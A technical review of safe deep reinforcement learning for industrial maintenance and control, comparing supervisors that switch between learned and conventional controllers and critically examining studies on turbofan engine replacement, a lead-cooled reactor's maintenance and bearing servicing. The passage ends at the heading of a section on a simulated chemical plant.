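# Safe deep reinforcement learning in industrial maintenance and control: supervisors that switch between learned and conventional controllers

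## Learned controllers, conventional controllers and the supervisor between them

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error to make a long series of decisions. Engineers have tried it on routine industrial decisions, such as when to replace an engine, how far to open a valve and how hard a robot arm should push. The trained network is a *learned controller*, which receives sensor readings and returns an action. The *conventional controller* is whatever did the job before, such as a fixed rule, a feedback loop, an optimiser or a written procedure that people follow.

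Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) observe in *DEPLOY-RL* that learned controllers often outperform conventional ones in simulation but rarely reach production where a failure could injure people or wreck equipment. One way to use them anyway is to keep both controllers connected and add a *supervisor*, a component that assesses the situation at each moment and decides which controller acts. How much this improves safety depends a good deal on which controller is in charge when the supervisor detects no problem.

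### Maintenance by breakdown, by calendar and by condition

Reactive maintenance means running a machine until it breaks and then fixing it. This costs nothing until the breakdown, which may happen at night, damage a neighbouring machine and keep a crew on overtime. Preventive maintenance is done at set intervals of calendar time or running hours. The US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory estimates that it saves an average of 12% to 18% over a purely reactive programme. The laboratory also warns that catastrophic failures remain likely under a fixed schedule, and that crews do unnecessary work, sometimes damaging parts. Shortening the interval reduces failures but increases unnecessary work.

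Predictive maintenance is done according to a machine's measured condition rather than at fixed intervals. PNNL uses engine oil as an example. Most drivers change it at a fixed interval of 3,000 to 5,000 miles, but a driver who had the oil tested in a laboratory might safely reach 10,000. The testing may cost more than it saves for a family car, but it can save money on a large compressor that holds gallons of oil.

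Maintenance decisions depend on *remaining useful life*, the number of hours, flights or operating cycles left before a machine fails. No sensor measures it, so engineers estimate it from vibration, temperature, oil debris and similar signs, and the estimate can be badly wrong. If they knew it exactly, they would replace each machine just before it failed. Because they don't, they may act too early and waste working life, or act too late and pay for a breakdown as well as the new part.

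Maintenance is a repeated decision under uncertainty, the kind of problem reinforcement learning addresses. *Hierarchical Framework for Interpretable and Probabilistic Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Chasparis and Kelleher, 2023) describes three possible actions. "Hold" runs the machine for another cycle, at the risk that it fails. "Repair" returns it to an earlier point in its life. "Replace" starts a new machine, whose lifespan is also unknown.

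### How a learned controller learns

*A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) introduces the vocabulary of reinforcement learning with the example of a reactor. The reactor's temperature and concentration readings together form its *state*, and setting the coolant flow is an *action*. The reactor then moves to a new state, though not always the expected one. In the example, a high coolant flow lowers the temperature 90% of the time, and a disturbance leaves it unchanged the other 10%. Each step has a numerical score, the *reward*. Control engineers usually minimise a cost instead, which is a reward with the sign reversed. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over time.

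The reward reflects the priorities of the people who write it. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Condition-Based Maintenance of Multi-Pump Equipment* (Yasuno, 2026) uses a reward that credits pumps for efficiency and subtracts the maintenance cost, the operating cost and the probability of failure multiplied by a weight. If an engineer sets that weight too low, even a well-trained policy will run the pumps too close to breakdown.

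Most methods also estimate a *value function*: the total reward to expect from a given state onwards. A common version, written Q(s, a), gives the expected total after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. Q-learning corrects this estimate after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state. The learning rate α sets how far each experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose a pump bearing has begun to vibrate and the current estimate for holding one more day is −20. The controller holds, nothing breaks, and the reward is 0. The next day's readings are worse, and the best action value in that state is −40. With γ at 0.9 and α at 0.1, the target is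 −36, and the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards it, to −21.6. Over many such updates, the penalty for a breakdown lowers the estimates for earlier days, when someone could still have prevented it.

A plant with dozens of sensors has too many states to list in a table, so deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network instead. The network also returns estimates for states that never occurred in training, with nothing to show that these are guesses, so a learned controller can perform well for months and then fail without warning. Two policies can also have the same expected cost even though one has low costs on most days and a rare disaster. Some methods therefore learn the whole distribution of outcomes, which is what "distributional" means in Yasuno's title.

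The update also explains why random trial is unacceptable on a real engine or reactor. To learn that holding is a mistake, the algorithm needs many cases, from different starting conditions, in which the controller held and the machine failed, and at the beginning of training its choices are close to random. A simulated failure uses only a fraction of a second of computing, but a failure on a test stand destroys an engine, and in a reactor a bad choice may send the temperature past the point where cooling can bring it down. Abbas and colleagues call such random interaction expensive or impossible in safety-critical industries. They add that the important decisions are rare in the data, because the right action on nearly every day of a machine's life is to hold, and a policy trained on such data may respond to irrelevant features.

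### The controllers already in the plant

Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers do most of the regulation in a process plant. A PID controller compares a measurement with its target, the setpoint, and computes an output from the error between them. The proportional term responds to the present error, so a reactor that is far too cool receives more heat than one that is slightly too cool. The integral term adds up past errors and removes a small offset that would otherwise persist. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and damps overshoot. The controller multiplies each term by a gain, and engineers tune the three gains to the process. Bloor and colleagues note that tuning is difficult when the process is complex or changes over time. A basic PID loop also doesn't forecast or represent the plant's limits, so engineers have to enforce those limits by other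 means.

Model predictive control (MPC) uses a mathematical model of the process to choose actions. At each step it computes the sequence of future actions that minimises an objective function over a fixed horizon, applies the first action, takes new measurements and solves the problem again. The optimisation includes limits explicitly, so if the temperature must stay under a ceiling, it excludes any plan whose predicted temperature crosses it. Bloor and colleagues stress this as the advantage of MPC over reinforcement learning, where keeping within limits is still a research field of its own. MPC needs a model accurate enough to trust and a computation that finishes before the next action is due. Both requirements become harder to meet as the process grows more nonlinear and uncertain.

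The *safety instrumented system* is separate from the controllers and the supervisor. It has its own sensors, logic and shutdown valves, which engineers keep apart from the control system so that one fault does not disable both. When a pressure or temperature passes a set limit, it forces the plant into a safe state, often by shutting it down. Engineers specify in advance how reliably it must do this, and it does not optimise the plant's operation. A shutdown spoils product and requires a restart, which has its own hazards. A supervisor that switches between controllers aims to keep the plant safe enough that the shutdown never triggers, but it does not replace the safety instrumented system.

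### Switching, blending and adding

A single line describes what the supervisor does with the two controllers:

action = g × learned + (1 − g) × conventional

The supervisor sets g, the weight given to the learned controller. The rule is a switch if g can only be 0 or 1, so that exactly one controller acts, and a blend if g can also take values in between. For example, if the conventional controller's output is a valve opening of 40% and the learned controller's is 60%, a switch uses one of those two values, while a blend with g at 0.25 opens the valve to 45%.

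Cramer, Sabirov and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Hybrid Ensemble Q-learning*, classify the ways of choosing the learned controller's weight. Some designs raise it on a schedule during training. Others tie it to the operating point, so that it is higher in some regions than in others, or to a measure of the network's uncertainty, such as the disagreement among several networks trained on the same task. The switch in *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) applies the learned policy in a given operating mode once the experience gathered there passes a threshold. Until then it uses a fallback, which is the controller or action that takes over when the learned controller is not trusted.

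Blending avoids abrupt jumps in the action, but unlike switching, it can average two safe actions into an unsafe one. If one controller steers a vehicle left around a pillar and the other steers right, blending their actions steers it into the pillar. Some decisions, such as whether to replace a bearing, have no halfway point, so the supervisor can only switch.

*Residual control* adds the outputs instead of weighting them against each other:

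action = conventional + learned correction

Two groups introduced residual reinforcement learning in 2018. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, Johannink, Bahl and colleagues used a hand-designed controller for the well-understood part of a robot's task and learning for contact and friction, which engineers find hard to model. In *Residual Policy Learning*, Silver, Allen and colleagues addressed tasks that already had a good but imperfect controller. *Residual MPC* (2025) added a learned correction to model predictive control for robot locomotion.

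On the valve, a correction of +5 gives an opening of 45%, the same as the blend. Setting g to 1 in the blend removes the conventional controller altogether, whereas residual control always leaves it running at full strength. Cramer and colleagues explain that this can limit performance, because a feedback controller may treat the correction as an outside disturbance and cancel part of it.

A combined controller can be untrustworthy even when the conventional controller inside it is trusted, because a large enough learned correction overrides the conventional output. Johannink and colleagues can claim that the robot's own motion is stable under the hand-designed controller only if they neglect the learned part. Some researchers have gone further and let the learned policy change the conventional controller's parameters, which, according to *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021), weakens any safety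 guarantee that controller could give. Restricting the correction to a simple linear form protects more of the guarantee but gives up some of the possible improvement. A supervisor can also monitor a residual controller and set the correction to zero when it detects a problem.

### Which controller acts by default

The switching formula does not specify the value of g when nothing seems wrong. Published designs use different values, and this changes what nearly every other term means.

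In the framework of Abbas and colleagues, the conventional controller is the default. A form of hidden Markov model infers from sensor data whether the machine is near failure. The learned controller acts only in that condition, and in every other state the algorithm's pseudocode returns the "default action". So g is normally 0 and rises to 1 near failure.

The Simplex architecture works the other way round. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides between them. The high-performance controller, here the learned one, normally runs the system, with g at 1. As the system nears an unsafe region, g drops to 0 and control switches to the safe controller, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) summarises. The monitor may check the learned controller's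 proposed actions as well as the system's state, as in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025). *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) requires only that the fallback already reach the goal reliably, even if it wastes energy, whether it comes from control theory, rules of thumb or engineering practice.

A hypothetical cooling-water pump shows why the choice of controller matters. Some of its bearings wear out sooner than others. The plant's conventional controller is a rule that replaces the bearing every 180 days. Engineers have also trained a learned controller that reads vibration and temperature each day and decides whether to replace the bearing or leave it in place.

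Suppose first that the conventional rule, a replacement calendar, is the default. The calendar sets the replacement date while the supervisor classifies the bearing as healthy. If the supervisor predicts on day 120 that failure is near, the learned controller takes over and picks the day of replacement. Once the new bearing is installed, the warning clears and the calendar restarts from zero, so control returns to the conventional rule when no replacement is urgent. If the supervisor misses the wear, the calendar stays in control with the next replacement due on day 180, and the bearing seizes on day 140. The plant would have had the same failure with the calendar alone.

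With the learned controller as the default, the same pump may run well past day 180, because the readings look good and a longer interval saves money. The supervisor monitors the pump for signs of danger and, when it detects them, switches to the conventional procedure, which is to start the standby pump, stop this one and replace the bearing. The critical handover now happens when the pump is already in danger, and it must happen while the procedure can still succeed, inside what engineers call the recoverable region. A flag raised ten seconds before the bearing seizes is too late. Returning the pump to the learned controller afterwards requires some evidence that the trouble is over. If the supervisor misses the danger, the learned controller may keep the pump running until the bearing seizes on day 240. This would be a new failure caused by the learned controller, since the bearing would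 have been replaced two months earlier under the calendar schedule.

The effect of a false alarm also depends on which controller is the default. If the conventional controller is the default, a false alarm on day 60 hands a healthy bearing to the learned controller, which may order a needless replacement if it was trained only on worn bearings. If the learned controller is the default, the same alarm triggers the conventional procedure, and some production is lost.

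The conventional default is not necessarily safer than the learned one. It limits the harm from a missed detection, provided that nobody has lengthened the old maintenance intervals or cancelled inspections in reliance on the new system. But it brings in the learned controller when conditions are abnormal, where data are scarcest and mistakes do the most harm, so even a correct flag carries risk. A learned default confines the network to ordinary operation, where it has the most experience, but safety then depends on the supervisor detecting in time that ordinary operation has ended. Both designs need a supervisor that is usually right. Abbas and colleagues assume one that reports the state exactly, with no missing data and no delay, so their analysis excludes the missed detections and false alarms that would still occur in a plant.

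### The dangers of training and the dangers of use

A learned controller can do harm both during training and in use, and a safeguard against one danger may not protect against the other. The danger during training is *unsafe exploration*, in which the algorithm tries actions whose effects it cannot yet predict, some of which damage equipment or hurt people. In use, exploration has usually stopped, and the danger is that the fixed policy must handle a fluid, a fault or a combination of readings that was absent from its training.

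Bloor and colleagues combine this division with a second one, between *statistical* safety, which keeps violations within a limit on average over many runs, and *hard* safety, which forbids a violation at any step. A reactor that overheats once in a thousand batches may easily satisfy an average limit. Process plants typically need hard safety in both phases, but standard constrained reinforcement learning mainly offers statistical safety for a finished policy.

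The usual ways of making training safe shift part of the risk from training to operation. Training in a simulator avoids damaging equipment, but the policy also learns from the simulator's inaccuracies. Learning from historical records requires no experiments, but the records contain only the actions the old controller took. The algorithm has to estimate the value of all other actions, and it tends to choose those it overestimates. Abbas and colleagues start the network as an imitation of the conventional controller, which reduces random exploration but does not show how the network will behave once it departs from what it copied.

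Records are also a poor basis for judging a finished policy. A new policy is installed because it acts differently from the old controller, but the standard method of estimating its performance from old data gives weight only to runs in which the old controller might have acted as the new policy would. Most industrial controllers are deterministic and always give the same action in the same state, so the method gives no useful estimate for a policy that chooses different actions.

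Jang and colleagues treat deployment as a separate decision made after training. The operator specifies the range of operating conditions, the highest acceptable probability of failure, the required statistical confidence and the fallback controller. Tests then determine whether to deploy the policy, reject it, or abstain and leave a PID or MPC controller in control. A wrong approval is the worse error because it can cause a safety violation, whereas an abstention sacrifices only the performance that the fallback gives up. Approval covers only the stated conditions and is given once, before use, while a supervisor has to assess the plant at every step afterwards.

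A supervisor can also be used during training, which changes what the network learns. If the supervisor always takes over before the bearing is badly worn, no pump breaks, but the network gets no training data on badly worn bearings. Its estimates for that condition are extrapolations, even if it has performed well on less worn bearings. An operator who removed the supervisor after a faultless training run would leave the network to control the pump in a condition it was never trained on.

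## When to replace a turbofan engine: a hidden Markov model that activates the learned agent

In *Interpretable Hidden Markov Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Hierarchical Framework for Predictive Maintenance*, Abbas, Chasparis and Kelleher (2022) developed their conventional-default design on aircraft engines. They called it a specialized reinforcement learning agent (SRLA) because the learned agent acts only near failure. In 2023, Abbas and colleagues added an initial training stage in which the network imitates an expert, and renamed the design BC-SRLA. They presented it as a general framework for safety-critical industries and also adapted it to process control.

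### Simulated engines that run to failure

Both papers use data from C-MAPSS (Commercial Modular Aero-Propulsion System Simulation), a NASA simulation of turbofan engines often used to test maintenance methods. Each engine's record has one row of sensor readings and operating conditions per flight cycle. The engine starts with an unknown amount of wear, its health declines at an accelerating rate, and the record ends when the engine fails.

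The FD001 data set has one operating condition and one kind of failure. FD002 has six operating conditions. FD003 has one operating condition but two kinds of failure, in the fan and in the high-pressure compressor. DS01 comes from a newer version of the data and also gives the engine's true health in every cycle.

The agent trains by replaying these records. "Hold" moves the agent to the next row of the same engine's record, and "replace" ends the episode and starts a different engine at its first row. At the last row the engine has failed and is replaced whatever the agent chooses. Abbas and colleagues left out the "repair" action because they had too little data for it. Since nothing the agent does affects how an engine wears, it only has to choose when to replace the engine.

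### Inferring health from sensor readings

A hidden Markov model assumes that the engine is always in one of a few states that no sensor measures. It consists of three sets of probabilities: for the state in which an engine starts, for moving from one state to another in a single cycle, and for the readings that each state produces. Training adjusts these until they fit the recorded readings as well as possible. The standard model has no place for operating conditions, so it may mistake a change of altitude or throttle for a change in health. An input-output hidden Markov model (IOHMM) lets both the transitions and the readings depend on those conditions. For each cycle it gives the probability of every hidden state:

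p_t(i) = P(x_t = S_i | U, Y, λ)

Here x_t is the hidden state at cycle t, S_i is one of the possible states, U stands for the operating conditions, Y for the sensor readings, and λ for the trained probabilities.

A model with only two states, "healthy" and "near failure", shows how the evidence builds up. Suppose the probability of "near failure" is 5% before the next flight, and the flight produces a vibration reading that is eight times likelier near failure than in good health. Bayes' rule gives

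0.05 × 8 / (0.05 × 8 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.30

"Healthy" is still the more probable state, so a supervisor that acts on the most probable state does not activate the agent yet. A second reading of the same kind raises the probability of "near failure" to about 77%, and the supervisor then activates the agent. This calculation ignores the chance that the engine deteriorates between the two flights. If a healthy engine had a 1% chance per cycle of moving to "near failure", the probability would be 78%.

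Abbas and colleagues base the decision on the most probable sequence of states instead of judging each cycle separately:

δ_t(i) = max P(x_1, …, x_t = i, Y_1, …, Y_t | U, λ), taken over all earlier states x_1, …, x_(t−1)

The Viterbi algorithm finds this sequence efficiently. Considering the whole sequence helps because a worn engine doesn't recover between flights. One good reading at cycle 151 may make "healthy" the more likely state for that cycle alone, but the algorithm rejects a sequence that goes from near failure to healthy and back again because its probability is very low.

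Training produces numbered states without names. The state that contains the last cycle of each engine's record is labelled "failure". In service, the agent acts when the current cycle falls in that state, and the default action applies otherwise. The labelling therefore needs records of engines that ran until they broke, and operators of safety-critical equipment try hard to prevent such failures.

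Some evidence suggests that the hidden states correspond to real engine conditions. In FD001, which has one kind of failure, every engine ended in the same state. In FD003, engines ended in either state 9 or state 14. The most informative sensor value for state 9 was the bypass ratio, which fits fan damage. For state 14, compressor outlet pressure, engine pressure ratio and fuel flow pointed to the compressor. FD003 doesn't record which engine had which fault, so the paper presents this match as a hypothesis. In DS01, where the true health is available, low-numbered states coincided with normal running and state 7 with failure. The paper shows this in plots of engine lives but gives no rate of missed detections or false alarms, so the accuracy of the supervisor, on which the whole arrangement depends, is unknown even in simulation.

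### The reward for waiting

The agent's reward takes one of three values:

- 0 for holding while the engine still works
- −c_r / t for replacing it at cycle t, before it fails
- −(c_r + c_f) / T if it fails at cycle T

Replacing an engine costs 100 (c_r), and failure adds 1,000 (c_f). The total is divided by the engine's age to give a cost per cycle, so the agent gains by waiting as long as the engine doesn't fail. For an engine that would fail at cycle 200, replacement costs 1.00 per cycle at cycle 100 and about 0.50 at cycle 199. Failure costs 5.50 per cycle, about the same as replacing the engine at cycle 18.

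At cycle 199, holding for one more cycle lowers the replacement cost from 0.5025 to 0.5000, while a failure would add 5. Ignoring the discount factor, holding is worthwhile only if the chance of failure in the next cycle is below 1 in 2,000. The supervisor does not use these costs. It picks the most probable explanation of the readings, which treats a missed detection and a false alarm as equally bad. In the two-state example, it therefore leaves an engine with a 30% chance of being near failure to the default. The delay in activating the learned agent is harmless if engines typically stay near failure for dozens of cycles, but dangerous if they do so for only two or three.

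### Choosing the penalty and the number of states

C-MAPSS contains no prices, so Abbas and colleagues set the replacement cost at 100 and tried three failure costs on FD001. They trained on 80% of the engines and tested on the rest. In this first search, the agent received sensor readings and operating conditions without a hidden Markov model. In a second search, they fixed the failure cost at 1,000 and gave the agent the state probabilities from hidden Markov models of different sizes.

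| Setting on FD001 | Average cost | Cycles left at replacement | Engines that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure cost 25 | 0.54 | 2.4 | 45% |
| Failure cost 500 | 0.61 | 7.5 | 5% |
| Failure cost 1,000 | 0.49 | 7.0 | 0% |
| 5 hidden states | 0.60 | 44.8 | 0% |
| 10 hidden states | 0.54 | 24.2 | 0% |
| 15 hidden states | 0.49 | 6.8 | 0% |
| 20 hidden states | 0.53 | 20.2 | 0% |
| 30 hidden states | 0.55 | 28.5 | 0% |

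With a failure penalty of 25, a breakdown costs only a quarter more than a planned replacement, and the agent let nearly half the engines fail. With a penalty of 1,000, none failed. The penalty was tuned to minimize average cost, which is an odd criterion because changing the penalty also changes what the cost measures. On a real fleet, the penalty should be based on the damage a failure does. The paper's more convincing argument for 1,000 is that, in a safety-critical system, avoiding a breakdown is worth losing a few cycles of engine life.

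Fifteen states gave the best result. With five, the agent replaced engines about 45 cycles early, presumably because such coarse states mix worn engines with moderately worn ones. The reason 20 states did so much worse than 15 is less clear. Each setting has a single result with no spread over repeated training runs, and the search used the test engines, so the choice of 15 may be partly luck.

### Results with six operating conditions

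The main comparison uses FD002. Systems 1 to 4 are the paper's own baselines, all deep reinforcement learning agents that act in every cycle. The last row is a 2020 method by Skordilis and Moghaddass. It uses a particle filter, which keeps many guesses about an engine's hidden wear and reweights them as readings arrive. The "ideal" cost is the cost of replacing every engine one cycle before it fails.

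| Method | What the agent receives | Average cost | Ideal ÷ average cost | Failed | Cycles left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | Sensor readings | 2.10 | 0.30 | 20% | 5.9 |
| System 2 | Sensor readings and operating conditions | 6.87 | 0.09 | 90% | 2.6 |
| System 3 | State probabilities from a standard hidden Markov model | 7.02 | 0.09 | 100% | 0.0 |
| System 4 | State probabilities from an IOHMM | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0% | 23.0 |
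| SRLA | Raw data, near failure only | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0% | 6.4 |
| Particle filter and deep RL | Estimated wear | 2.02 | 0.96 | 0% | not given |

SRLA's average cost was 0.69, against an ideal of 0.64, and no engine failed. When the operating conditions varied, System 3, the best baseline on FD001, cost as much as letting every engine break down, so it had in effect learned always to hold. Adding operating conditions to the raw readings helped slightly on FD001 but raised the failure rate from 20% to 90% on FD002. More information shouldn't make a well-trained agent so much worse, so part of the gap between SRLA and these baselines may reflect unstable training. System 4 came closest to SRLA, but it differs from the other baselines in its network as well as its inputs. It uses a recurrent network with 468,000 parameters, while they use a simpler one with 37,000.

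The particle-filter method came slightly closer to its ideal cost, with a ratio of 0.96 against 0.94 for the method of Abbas and colleagues. It was tested on a different random selection of engines, with an ideal cost of 1.93, so only the ratios are comparable. Abbas and colleagues claim in their abstract that their method is superior to earlier work, but in their discussion of results they call the two methods comparable, which the figures support. Their method does have the advantage that its hidden states give a maintenance engineer some idea of what is wrong.

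The SRLA paper doesn't give the number of FD002 engines in its test. Skordilis and Moghaddass trained on 80 of the 260 available engines and tested on 20, but the SRLA test may have used a different split. The baselines' failure rates of 20%, 90% and 100% are consistent with a test on 10 or 20 engines, but not on 52, a fifth of the full set, because no whole number of failures among 52 engines rounds to 20%. With 20 engines, a method with a true failure rate of 10% would still have about a 12% chance of showing no failures.

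Part of the gap between the agent's cost and the ideal may be an artefact of how the two were calculated. Koutas and Straub (2025), in *Leaf It to Renewal*, warn that averaging the cost rates of individual machines gives a different answer from dividing the total cost by the total service life. For example, two engines replaced after 100 and 300 cycles, at a cost of 100 each, have individual rates of 1.00 and 0.33, which average 0.67. Dividing their total cost of 200 by their total life of 400 cycles gives 0.50. Abbas and colleagues define the agent's cost as an average over engines but compute the ideal from totals. Their upper cost limit for FD002 implies that the test engines lived about 157 cycles on average. Replacing such engines 6.4 cycles early would give a cost rate of about 0.67 when computed from totals, so the agent's real loss may be nearer 0.03 than 0.05.

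The paper reports no cost for the simplest policy, which is to replace the engine as soon as the hidden Markov model identifies a near-failure state. According to the paper, the learned agent was added because the model's states are too coarse to pick out the last cycle before failure. But without the simple policy's cost, we can't tell how much of SRLA's performance comes from the agent and how much from the supervisor.

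### Behavioural cloning, proposed but not tested

Behavioural cloning is the imitation stage that the 2023 framework adds before the agent learns from rewards. The network minimises the squared difference between its own action and the expert's:

L = ½ (a_network − a_expert)²

This measure works poorly when a decision is rare. Suppose "hold" is coded as 0 and "replace" as 1, and the expert replaced an engine at cycle 150. A network that always outputs 0 has a loss of 0.5 in the last cycle and 0 in the other 149, an average of about 0.003. This low average makes the network look like an excellent copy of the expert, even though it would never replace an engine. Training only on near-failure cycles would reduce the imbalance, which is an argument for combining cloning with the supervisor.

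Abbas and colleagues never tested the claim that cloning makes learning safer in this framework. In their comparison, the row for their method is still labeled SRLA and repeats the 2022 figures, and they don't compare runs with and without cloning. The claim therefore rests only on the general argument that cloning reduces random exploration.

### What happens when the supervisor is wrong

In the algorithm that Abbas and colleagues published in 2022, the default action is "do nothing (hold)", although they describe the expert's decisions as a safety net for situations that the agent never met in training. Outside the near-failure state, no calendar or inspection triggers a replacement, so an engine that the supervisor never flags runs until it breaks. The pump in the earlier example was better protected, because it would still have received a new bearing on day 180 under its replacement calendar.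 The 2023 pseudocode has the more general "default action", which an operator could set to follow a calendar, but nobody has reported results for that arrangement on these engines.

The zero in the failure column also depends on the paper's assumptions of a perfect model, complete data and no delay. If a supervisor missed one engine in a hundred, each miss would cost about 7.02 instead of 0.69. That would add 0.06 to the average cost, more than the gap between SRLA and the ideal. Missing data can cause such a miss. In the two-state example, if the second vibration reading never arrives, the probability stays near 30% and the default stays active. A delay of a few cycles could also cause failures, since the agent left only 6.4 cycles unused on average, and some engines must have had fewer.

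The experiments used only simulated records. The agent chose when to end a record, and no one switched between controllers on a running engine. The results support the modest conclusion that a network trained only on the last stage of an engine's life can time replacements well, given a supervisor that recognises that stage. They provide little evidence about safety if the supervisor errs.

### Costs and imitation in place of a switch

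Penalizing failure and imitating an existing rule can also work without a supervisor. *A sequential decision problem formulation and deep reinforcement learning solution* (Hao, Di Maio and Zio, 2023) uses both methods to plan maintenance for a computer model of ALFRED, a conceptual European design for a lead-cooled nuclear reactor. The model covers seven parts of the reactor's control system: four sensors, a turbine valve, a water pump and the control rods. Each day the agent receives the power plan for the next few days and an estimate of each part's remaining life, with a typical error of ten days, and then decides what to service.

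The reward is revenue minus the costs of shutdowns and maintenance. A normal day earns €720,000, and a day of flexible output, when the reactor follows demand, earns €900,000. A safe shutdown costs €720,000 a day and a severe one €1.2 million. Preventive work on a part costs €1,500, and repair after a failure costs €6,200.

The conventional rule services any part with an estimated remaining life of 35 days or less. The network first learned to imitate this rule from 500 simulated runs. It then trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that keeps each policy update small to avoid ruining the policy in a single update. From then on, the 35-day rule no longer controlled any decisions. Imitation only set the starting point for further learning, whereas a supervisory switch would have kept the rule available to take over.

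Over 100 simulated five-year runs, the 35-day rule earned an average of €1.18 billion and the learned policy €1.44 billion. The learned policy serviced the thermal-power sensor, whose failure nearly always leads to a severe shutdown, at about 53 days of remaining life. For several less critical parts it waited until about 28 days. It also moved work to days without flexible output. Severe shutdowns fell from 0.03 to about 0.01 per run, but safe shutdowns rose from 0.01 to 0.04, and the reactor's overall unreliability was slightly higher than under the rule. Because failures are priced, the policy makes expensive ones rarer and accepts more cheap ones when that is profitable. The shutdown rates correspond to only a handful of shutdowns in 100 runs, so the differences are uncertain.

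The absolute figures also call for caution. At the failure rates that Hao and colleagues list, the seven parts together would fail about 0.2 times in five years, but 38 failures occurred per run under their repair-after-failure strategy. They also left out backup components and protection systems, a simplification they regard as conservative.

A follow-up shows how a learned policy can lose a protection that the old rule provided. Hao, Di Maio and Zio (2023), in *Flexible operation and maintenance optimization of aging cyber-physical energy systems*, added control software that gradually runs out of memory until someone restarts it. The conventional strategy restarts it every 730 days. An agent trained without a model of this ageing never restarted it. That agent averaged 3.33 software failures per run, compared with 1.84 for the conventional strategy, and earned €1.02 billion, compared with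 €1.15 billion. When the training model included the ageing, the agent averaged 0.03 software failures per run and earned €1.41 billion. The first agent did not learn to restart the software, despite high penalties for shutdowns, because its simulator contained no such failures. A supervisor that monitored free memory or kept the old restart schedule could have limited the damage.

### Constraints, and the comparison with simple rules

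An agent trained with a penalty may still accept a failure when the reward outweighs the penalty. A *constrained Markov decision process* sets a separate limit, so the agent maximises its expected reward while keeping the expected number of failures, or another undesirable quantity, at or below d. The standard solution subtracts μ × (failures − d) from the reward and raises the multiplier μ for as long as the agent exceeds the limit, so the algorithm finds the penalty and the engineer sets only d. Because the limit applies to an average, this method provides only statistical safety.

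In *Planning or Learning*, Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat (2026) leave that method to future work and test two simpler ones. They also compare learned maintenance policies with a threshold rule, which was not done for SRLA. Six bearings from a run-to-failure data set wear out in parallel, and one crew can service one bearing per step. A service costs 25, a running bearing costs 1 per step, and the failure penalty ranges from 100 to 10,000. The threshold rule services bearings with less than a quarter of their life left. A planner searches 20 steps ahead for the cheapest schedule without failures. The learned policies come from PPO and from DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning. All of them receive accurate information about remaining life.

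The table below gives results for the highest penalty. The costs are for bearings that repeat their original life exactly after service, and the last column gives failures when the new life is random.

| Method | Cost | Failures, repeated lives | Failures, random lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule | 231,336 | 0 | 0 |
| Planner | 49,176 | 0 | 0 |
| DQN | 66,856 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| PPO | 54,780 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
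| PPO with action mask | 73,921 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

DQN let nearly every bearing fail even when each failure cost 400 times as much as a service. At penalties of 5,000 and below it let all six fail, and its total cost was still lower than the planner's. The cost model explains much of this, because a failed bearing incurs no further charge, not even for lost production. The six original lives add up to 7,534 steps, and DQN's cost at a penalty of 100 is exactly 7,534 plus six penalties. Keeping all six bearings running for the 8,000 steps of an episode costs nearly 48,000 before any servicing. Letting all six fail therefore costs less than the planner's schedule until the penalty reaches about 6,900 per failure. Lee and colleagues also kept whichever version of each network had the lowest total cost in evaluation, which would favour letting bearings fail. Only the results at a penalty of 10,000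 show the agents failing at their own objective of minimising total cost.

The paper suggests that the discount factor may be to blame. One of the bearings lasts 797 steps, and at a factor of 0.99 per step, a penalty of 10,000 that far ahead is worth about 3 today, less than the price of a service. At a factor of 0.999, the same penalty would be worth about 4,500, but DQN still averaged 5.3 failures. Discounting therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the paper lists other possible causes, such as the exploration schedule and errors in the network's estimates.

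Neither of the simpler safeguards solved the problem. Multiplying the failure penalty by ten during training had almost no effect on DQN and an inconsistent effect on PPO. The *action mask*, which forbids the agent to do nothing while any working bearing has less than a quarter of its life left, reduced failures more clearly, and PPO had none in one setting. But the agent could still satisfy the mask by servicing a healthy bearing while the worn one failed. Switching to the threshold rule would have prevented this, because the rule also determines which bearing to service.

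The threshold rule never failed, but its cost was nearly five times the planner's. The published prices imply that it serviced a bearing in about 7,600 of the 8,000 steps. Servicing a bearing once each time its remaining life fell to a quarter would take roughly 65 services and cost about 49,600, within 1% of the planner's cost. The high cost therefore appears to come from how this rule was set up, and a sensible threshold would be much harder for any learned policy to beat. This conclusion assumes accurate estimates of remaining life, which a plant does not have.

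Koutas and Straub acknowledge that deep reinforcement learning often performs best in studies, but they argue that industry prefers simple rules because failure data are scarce and engineers need to understand the decision. Their rule represents the uncertain remaining life as a probability distribution. At each opportunity for maintenance, it compares the cost of replacing the part now with the cost of waiting until the next opportunity, including the long-run cost of continuing with new parts. At the prices used for FD002, where a good policy costs about 0.64 per cycle, waiting ten cycles saves about 6.4 and a failure adds 1,000, so waiting is worthwhile only while the chance of failure before the next opportunity is below about 0.6%. On a simulator and on C-MAPSS, rules derived in this way performed about as well as rules with optimised thresholds and were less prone to overfitting when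 data were scarce. The study compared these rules only with other rules, so it does not show how they would perform against SRLA.

An airline can't replace an engine after just any flight, and Koutas and Straub cite 5 to 10 flight cycles between decisions as realistic. In its main result, SRLA replaced engines with 6.4 cycles left on average, on the assumption that it could act in every cycle. If decisions were possible only every ten cycles, an engine would often fail before an agent that waited this long had its next chance to replace it.

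## Controlling a simulated chemical plant: a learned correction added to a PID controller

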